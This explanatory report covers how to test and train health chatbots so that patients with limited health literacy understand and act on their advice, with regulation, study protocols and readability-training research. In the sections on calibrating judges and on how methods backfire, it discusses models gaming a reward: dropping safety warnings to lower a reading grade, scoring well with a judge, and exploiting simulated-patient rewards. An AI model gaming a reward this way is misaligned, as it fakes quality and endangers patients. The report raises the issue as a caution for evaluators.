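Most of the methods used to test leaflets would be easy to apply to chatbots. A chatbot company could list the main messages in advance, recruit people who read poorly, ask them to answer questions in their own words, and avoid averaging dangerous misunderstandings with harmless ones. It could also test the answers as patients see them on a phone, just as leaflet companies test the printed leaflet.

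One test isn't enough for a chatbot, because it writes a new answer each time and its maker may replace the model within months. European regulators allow "bridging", in which a company relies on the test of a similar leaflet. A chatbot company might want to do the same after each update, but it would first have to show that the new answers are similar to the ones already tested.

Neither set of rules applies to ordinary chatbot answers. The European duty concerns package leaflets, and the American law concerns drug labels, whose wording must be "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual". Non-prescription drugs may bring such rules closer to chatbots. Under the FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024), a company can sell some drugs without a prescription if it adds a safeguard, beyond the label, to ensure people choose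 or use them correctly. An interactive questionnaire could be one, and the company would have to show that it works.

For generative AI more broadly, the United States is still consulting. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it and asked for views on assessing risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper sets no requirements. Patients, health care providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

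In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes the proposed framework as having two axes: how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. As the Chamber describes them, neither axis covers a correct output that the patient misreads. The Chamber also wants the FDA to leave out software that is not legally a medical device, which could exclude many general-purpose chatbots.

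### How much do the answers vary?

A chatbot's answers vary, so the next patient may never see the one an evaluation tested. Pu, Chang and colleagues measured this variation in *Challenges of Auditing* (September 2026). In April, they sent 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each, through both ChatGPT and the API, the programming interface that most researchers use. In August, they added ChatGPT Health, which ran on GPT-5.3.

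They noted which of five levels of care each answer mentioned, from self-care to calling 911, and compared the repeated answers to each question:

Overlap = levels mentioned in both answers ÷ levels mentioned in either answer

If one answer mentions self-care, a routine appointment and the emergency department, and the next mentions only self-care and the emergency department, they share two of the three options, an overlap of 67%. The average overlap ranged from 69% to 75%.

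The main recommendation did not necessarily change in a quarter of cases. The answers mentioned about three levels of care on average with GPT-5.3 and four with GPT-5.4, so dropping one "if it gets worse" sentence is enough to reduce the overlap. But a patient could need that sentence to know when to call an ambulance. Some of the variation may also come from the coding, which GPT-5.4 did.

The wording depended on how the researchers reached the model.

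| Average per answer | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT Health | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 268 | 377 | 373 | 425 | 451 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Asks the user for more information | 54% | 76% | 91% | 77% | 52% |

With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT gave more readable answers than the API and asked for information more often, but both differences reversed with GPT-5.4. A comprehension test through the API could therefore misrepresent what patients read, and researchers could not safely have used the differences found with one model to adjust results for the next. ChatGPT Health also failed to activate for eight of the 50 questions, all about somebody else's health, so a daughter asking on her father's behalf may get a different service from the one he would get. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers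 to give researchers access to the version that consumers use.

Three runs are also too few to find rare failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5% of its answers, the chance that three answers contain none is 0.95³, or 86%. It takes 59 answers to reduce the chance of seeing none below 5%. If 300 independent answers contain no dangerous advice, the true rate is probably below about 1% (3 ÷ 300).

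### A protocol for the blood-thinner question

Suppose a company has revised its chatbot to put the most important action first and wants to know whether this helps people with limited health literacy. It could test the old and new versions on the case of the man with black stools.

1. Three doctors agree in advance on the right action, which is to go to an emergency department now without stopping apixaban. They also settle borderline responses. Calling an ambulance counts as right, for example, and phoning a surgery that is closed until Monday counts as wrong.
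2. A group of 41 lay people read a card describing the man's situation and type what they would ask. Some will probably forget to mention apixaban, as real patients might.
3. A researcher sends each message five times to each version, always in a new chat and through the app that patients use. If the chatbot asks a question, the researcher answers it from the card. This produces 205 conversations per version.
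4. Two doctors who don't know which version they are reading judge whether each conversation recommends the right action.
5. The company recruits 820 adults whose S-TOFHLA scores show limited health literacy, many of them over 60, through places such as community centres and older people's groups. It randomly assigns each person to one conversation, so that two people read each.
6. An interviewer asks the questions aloud while the reader can still see the conversation.

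Each reader sees only one conversation because practice can affect the results. The Tübingen participants did slightly better with their second letter, whichever version it was.

| Order | Question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Imagine that this is happening to you. What would you do?" | Action |
| 2 | "How soon?" | Action |
| 3 | "Why?" | Reason for the choice |
| 4 | "How sure are you, from 1 to 5?" | Confidence |
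| 5 | "What did the chatbot tell you to do, how soon and why?" | Comprehension |
| 6 | "What would make you call an ambulance?" | Comprehension |
| 7 | "What would you do about your apixaban?" | Comprehension and action |
| 8 | "Here is a list of local services. Show me where you would go." | Carrying out the advice |

Readers make their decision before answering questions about the chatbot's advice, because the questions would make them reread it and might change their minds. For a similar reason, the FDA asks for self-selection decisions before questions about medical history.

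The study then needs separate scores for correctness, comprehension and action to help identify what to repair. Correctness is how well the conversation matches the doctors' standard, comprehension is how well the reader's account matches the conversation, and action is how well the reader's choice matches the doctors' standard. A reader who accurately reports bad advice and follows it would score well on comprehension and badly on action.

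| Advice correct? | Reader understood it? | Reader chose the right action? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The wording or order of the answer is at fault |
| Yes | Yes | No | The reader doubts the advice or sees an obstacle, such as cost |
| No | Yes | No | The chatbot gave clear but wrong advice |
| Yes | No | Yes | The reader was frightened or already knew what to do |

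The company should also count the readers who are wrong but rate their confidence at 4 or 5, because they are the least likely to phone someone to check.

This protocol doesn't test delayed recall because the man should be in hospital within hours. For advice about taking a new tablet or caring for a wound at home, a call two days later to test recall would be worth the expense.

### How many readers does it need?

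Suppose that 45% of readers choose the right action with the old version and that the company hopes for 55% with the new one. The number of readers needed per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 − 0.45)² ≈ 390

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Smaller improvements require far more people, and detecting a rise from 45% to 50% would take about 1,560 per version.

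The formula assumes that the readers are independent, but two people who read the same conversation are likely to respond somewhat alike. If *m* people read each conversation and *ρ* measures how similar their results are, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With two readers per conversation and an assumed *ρ* of 0.05, the factor is 1.05, which raises 390 to 410 and gives the total of 820.

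Recruiting more readers could not fully make up for using fewer conversations. With only ten conversations per version, the results could never be more precise than those from 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 independent readers. A study that shows everyone the same answer can support conclusions only about that answer.

At 15 minutes each, the interviews would take 205 hours. Finding the participants might take even longer. If one in three people qualifies, the company has to screen 2,460, and the seven-minute reading test alone would take 287 hours. It would make sense to start with a few European-style rounds of ten people, which would reveal the worst problems within days, and run the large study later, on an improved version.

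The new version of the chatbot could clearly beat the old one in this study and still be unsafe. If 55% of its readers chose correctly, for example, 45% would still choose wrongly. The company should therefore also set a minimum for the new version, as the FDA asks of drug makers. If the minimum were 80%, about 84% of the 410 readers would have to choose correctly for the whole confidence interval to be above it.

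The readers in this protocol can't ask follow-up questions, so the protocol may underrate a chatbot that explains things well when asked. A second study could let people describe the man's symptoms and talk to the chatbot themselves. A third, equivalent to an actual-use study, would contact consenting users a day or two after they asked a real health question, ask what they did, and check their answers against medical records where possible. Randomly giving a bleeding patient a confusing answer would be unethical, so the third study could compare only versions that had passed the earlier ones.

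### Using people to calibrate cheaper tests

A company could use one study that interviews 820 people to find out how far to trust an automatic test, since no company will repeat those interviews after every update. Guidroz and colleagues did something similar when they built their readability scorer. They compared its ratings with human ratings of 129 pairs of texts and used its mistakes to improve its instructions. But the human raters judged how easy the texts were, so the scorer was tuned to predict their impressions rather than comprehension.

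The blood-thinner study would provide a better standard. A language model could act as a judge, predicting from each of the 410 recorded conversations whether a reader would choose the right action, and the company could compare those predictions with what people chose. The company should use some of the conversations to improve the judge and the rest to test it. Conversations that began with the same patient's message should all go in the same set, or the test will overstate the judge's accuracy.

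If the judge turns out to be useful but too generous, the human results can correct it:

Corrected rate = judge's pass rate on new answers − (judge's pass rate − human success rate on the tested answers)

Suppose the judge passes 88% of the tested conversations, but only 62% of their readers choose the right action. If the judge then passes 90% of 5,000 new answers, the corrected estimate of how many readers would choose the right action is 90 − (88 − 62) = 64%. The margin of error would be roughly ±5 percentage points. Nearly all of it would come from the human study, so more automatic tests would hardly reduce it.

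The correction works only while the new answers resemble the tested ones. It could become wrong if an update changes the chatbot's style or if the chatbot is trained to score well with the judge. A smaller human study after each major update would show whether the correction still holds. Developers should not be able to use the results for training.

Calibration can also show that an automatic test is useless. In the Oxford study, simulated patients' scores barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. Subtracting a constant could have lowered those scores to a realistic average, but a developer still would not have known which answers to fix.

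## How can a chatbot be built to give advice that patients can use?

The easiest way to change a chatbot's answers is to add an instruction to its prompt. With more effort, developers can train a model to write plainly, to teach, or to ask questions before giving advice. Researchers have shown that each method changes the answers, but they have seldom tested whether patients then understand more or act better.

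### Asking for simpler answers

*REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on 533 questions from public health websites, such as "How can I quit smoking?" The prompt asked for simple words, a fifth-grade reading level and an answer of about 50 words. The target was a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6 with no medical jargon.

Most models simplified more than necessary. On questions that asked for advice, 18 of the 25 models averaged below grade 6. GPT-4o wrote at grade 4.3 and o4-mini at 3.1, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at 9.0. Naming a school grade in the prompt therefore makes the text simpler but does not reliably produce the requested level.

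To test whether the replies kept the important information, GPT-4.1 turned each expert-reviewed reference answer into a multiple-choice question, which GPT-4o-mini had to answer using only the tested model's reply. For advice questions, GPT-4o-mini succeeded with 81% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's replies and 62% of Qwen2.5-32B's, which were written at a grade 2.8 reading level. It also succeeded with about 81% of o4-mini's replies, which were also very simple, so very simple text does not have to lose more information. The test covers only one fact per question, and no patients read the replies.

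Changing the tone can also lower the reading grade. Barone and colleagues found that, on questions from an online consultation site, prompting for empathy lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's reading grade by nearly eight, but GPT-5's by only 4.5, from 17.6 to 13.1. On the government-website questions, GPT-5's empathetic answers and its rewrites of expert answers had almost the same grade (10.0 and 10.3). But patients rated the rewrites much easier to understand than the empathetic answers (4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.5).

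An instruction to use simple words doesn't specify which advice should come first. The *REPQA* prompt also includes an instruction to use "a positive sentiment", which suits a question about smoking but could make black stools sound harmless.

*CARE-Bench* tested a different instruction, to be brief, safe and action-oriented. One of its examples shows why this might help. In May 2026, a researcher told ChatGPT-5.5 only "I feel dizzy" and asked what to do. The chatbot recommended sitting down, listed about a dozen reasons to call 911, and went through common causes. It didn't ask the questions it needed to give proper advice until the end.

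The researchers sorted answers from 11 models by whether they asked for more information or recommended self-care, routine care or urgent care. Telling the models to be action-oriented improved ten of them. On a scale where 100 is perfect, scores rose from between 31 and 50 to between 47 and 63. But when the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the answers given with this instruction did so. The instruction may encourage models to recommend something too soon.

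### Training on a readability score

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes several answers to the same question, a formula scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Qiu and colleagues did this with 36,060 health questions and the reward

*r* = −(|π − 6| + ρ + 50ν)

Here π is the Flesch-Kincaid grade and ρ is the percentage of words on a list of 2,058 medical terms. The last term, ν, is 1 if a language model judges the answer useless and 0 otherwise. The highest possible reward is zero. An answer at grade 8 with 3% medical terms gets a reward of −5, and one at grade 6 with 1% gets −1. The version shown below also applies the jargon penalty mainly to the medical terms, which count three times as much as other words.

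| Advice questions | Reading grade | Medical terms | Key fact retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 7.9 | 3.3% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt | 3.6 | 2.3% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, training | 5.3 | 0.9% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 7.6 | 4.1% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt | 5.2 | 2.7% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, training | 5.4 | 1.4% | 65% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that training for readability often reduces accuracy. Both models in the table were less accurate after training than in their original answers, but training was not always worse than prompting. Qwen retained more information after training than with the prompt in all four categories of question, perhaps because the prompt pushed its answers well below the target grade. With the prompt, Llama's answers reached almost the same reading grade as after training without losing information, though they used about twice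 as many medical terms.

The lost details could matter to a patient. When asked about cholesterol medicines, one trained model still named statins but merged fibrates, niacin and several other types into a single vague sentence, so someone who takes a fibrate would not find their medicine in the answer.

The reward makes such losses likely because it penalises only answers that are entirely useless, not those that leave out a fact or get one wrong. Google's simplifier lost points for missing and false claims, but its output could be checked against the original text, whereas the 36,060 training questions here came without reference answers.

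### Teaching through conversation

Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, based the reward on comprehension instead. Their chatbot explains a hospital discharge note by talking with the patient and asking questions about it. They trained it in five steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote 10,000 discharge notes for invented patients. For each note, it also wrote a multiple-choice test and a sample conversation between an educator and the patient.
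2. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough for mobile devices, to imitate the conversations for 8,000 of the notes.
3. With other notes, the chatbot then taught a simulated patient, played by GPT-4o-mini.
4. The simulated patient took the test, and its share of correct answers became the chatbot's reward. Seven right answers out of ten earned 0.7.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusted the chatbot to earn higher rewards, and the cycle continued with new conversations.

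The chatbot's language became simpler mostly before training with the comprehension reward began. Its reading grade fell from 10.8 to 7.6 when it learned to imitate the conversations, and then only to 7.2 with the reward, which mainly made its replies shorter. Jang and colleagues suggest that long replies contained unnecessary information that lowered the simulated patient's score.

In a test of the chatbot, 13 students each had a 15-minute text chat with an educator about a discharge note that only the educator could see. The educator was the chatbot, another student or an expert, and the students did not know which.

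| Educator | Participants | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Another student | 5 | 65.0% |
| Chatbot | 4 | 71.9% |
| Expert | 4 | 75.0% |

Groups of four and five are far too small to support Jang and colleagues' claim that the chatbot surpassed non-expert humans. If each participant had eight questions, for example, the chatbot and the expert would differ by a single answer. The students also averaged 33 to 36 out of 36 on the S-TOFHLA, a health literacy test, so none of them was likely to have limited health literacy. No group read only a plain-language version of the note, which might have worked as well as the chatbot.

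In the test, participants often asked several things in one message. The human educators dealt with them one by one, but the chatbot had learned from conversations with strict turn-taking and could not do this.

### Asking before advising

A chatbot can also ask for information the patient has left out. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) at Google developed a "Wayfinding AI" to do this, which they describe in *Towards Better Health Conversations*. They interviewed 33 Americans who tried versions of it on their own health questions between February and June 2025.

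In the first round, eight of ten people preferred a chatbot that asked questions for four turns to one that answered immediately. All ten answered the questions. In the second round, the chatbot gave long answers, with questions sometimes at the end and sometimes in the middle. Only one of ten people answered them directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical.

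People said they valued the long answers even though they had skimmed them and missed the chatbot's questions. A developer who relied on these opinions would have kept the design that stopped the conversation from working. Sayres and colleagues instead moved the questions into the main column of the screen and put the best answer so far beside them.

A further 130 people tried this version of Wayfinding AI and an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. Wayfinding AI's first reply contained a specific question in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for ordinary Gemini. Conversations about the cause of symptoms lasted 5.0 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with ordinary Gemini. People found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to them, but they had no clear preference for which chatbot to use next time. The researchers had told them not to act on the information and did not test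 what they understood. The chatbots differed in screen layout as well as model, so the study cannot show whether the layout or the model helped.

Instructions alone can produce some of the benefit. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, which ran from November 2025 to May 2026, compared chatbots that all used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same interface but had different hidden instructions. One was told to gather context, explain what to expect, answer questions and build a list of topics for the doctor. After the conversation, 73.8% of its users felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of users whose chatbot had minimal instructions. Clinicians judged 67.2% of the conversations they reviewed from the first group to be comprehensive, compared with 50.6% from the second.

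The extra structure did not seem to make more people quit, since about 42% stopped before the end with each kind of chatbot. Clinicians' and participants' ratings were not significantly correlated, so neither set of ratings can replace the other.

These people were curious about a symptom or preparing for an appointment, and they had time for questions. The man with black stools has already said enough to show that he needs a hospital, so four rounds of questions would only delay him. A sensible rule is for the chatbot to ask first only when the answer could change what the patient should do now, as it clearly could for the dizzy patient.

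### What a usable answer contains

Suppose the woman with the swollen calf has mentioned her flight, and it is Friday evening. A usable answer might read:

> See a doctor tonight. If your surgery is closed, go to an urgent care centre or a hospital emergency department. A sore, swollen calf after a long flight can mean a blood clot. Call an ambulance if you become short of breath, get chest pain, cough up blood or faint. If you can't get there or are worried about the cost, tell me now and we'll look for another way to see someone tonight. I want to check that I explained this clearly. Where will you go, and when?

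It has five elements, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Element | In the answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended action first | "See a doctor" | Indirect. Google's users overlooked questions inside long answers, and people who tested medicine leaflets often failed to find information. |
| A time limit | "tonight" | Interviews and group discussions only. |
| Signs the patient can check | Breathlessness, chest pain, coughing up blood, fainting | Surveys show that people miss warning signs, but not which wording prevents this. |
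| What to do if the step is impossible | The closed surgery, transport and cost | Polls show that these obstacles are common, but not that a backup plan overcomes them. |
| A check of understanding | "Where will you go, and when?" | Mostly the use of teach-back by clinicians. The closest chatbot test had 13 students. |

Support for most of these elements therefore comes from general communication research and common sense. Researchers could test the elements cheaply by removing one at a time and asking readers what they would do.

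A backup plan has to suit the patient's circumstances. Mittal and colleagues note that users of the three WhatsApp chatbots they studied had limited medical knowledge, mostly did not speak English as a first language, and were often limited in what they could spend, what they could eat and what care they could get. A patient who eats from a fixed canteen menu, for instance, can't use ordinary dietary advice. A chatbot won't have these details in advance, but it can prompt the patient for them.

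The closing question lets the chatbot correct a mistake. If the woman replies that she will phone her surgery on Monday, the chatbot can tell her again to go tonight.

### How these methods can backfire

A model trained on a readability formula can learn to write choppy text. The plain answer about black stools contains the sentence "Don't stop apixaban on your own, because a blood clot could form." Splitting this into two sentences by removing "because" lowers the reading grade of the whole answer from 6.8 to 5.8. Under the reading-grade part of the *REPQA* reward, that edit gains 0.6 points, while deleting the instruction to go to hospital loses only 0.1. But after the edit, the man may not realize that stopping the drug could cause the clot.

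The fixed target of grade 6 at least removes the incentive to keep chopping up the text. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a different reward, based on length, varied wording and punctuation. The trained model wrote longer answers with clearer sections, which the paper describes as easier for patients to interpret. Clearer sections may well help, but rewarding length also encourages the model to add text that patients then have to search.

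Rewarding comprehension avoids these problems only if the simulated reader has the same difficulties as a patient, and simulated patients have proved a poor guide to real ones. In the discharge-note project, GPT-4o-mini wrote the training notes and tests, simulated the patient and judged the quality of the conversations. It can interpret "INR" without help, so the chatbot may get no extra reward for explaining the term. A simulated patient could also pass a multiple-choice test by matching a word in the question to a word in the chat. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patient may not behave like a real one.

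*ResidencyRL* (2026) partly supports training on simulated patients. Before training, its model ended one interview about a possible mini-stroke after five exchanges and invented a medical history it had not asked about. Training made the model's interviews more complete, and the improvements carried over to other evaluations, which the paper takes as evidence that the model had not merely learned to exploit the reward. These results are reasonable evidence that the model interviews better, but they do not show that patients understand its advice.

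Adapting to the patient carries a different risk. A chatbot that infers low education from spelling mistakes could talk down to a retired nurse who types badly, or leave out details that a less educated patient would have wanted. Models write more simply when a prompt mentions little schooling, and they give slightly less complete answers to less technical questions. Few studies have examined how often patients feel patronised or whether they then ignore the advice.

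A chatbot would be safer if it wrote plainly for everyone and let people ask for more detail. It can still vary its explanations and examples, but two people with the same symptoms should get the same action, time limit and warning signs. Developers can check this without recruiting participants by describing the same case twice, once as a nurse would and once as someone who left school at 15 might, and comparing what the chatbot tells each of them to do.
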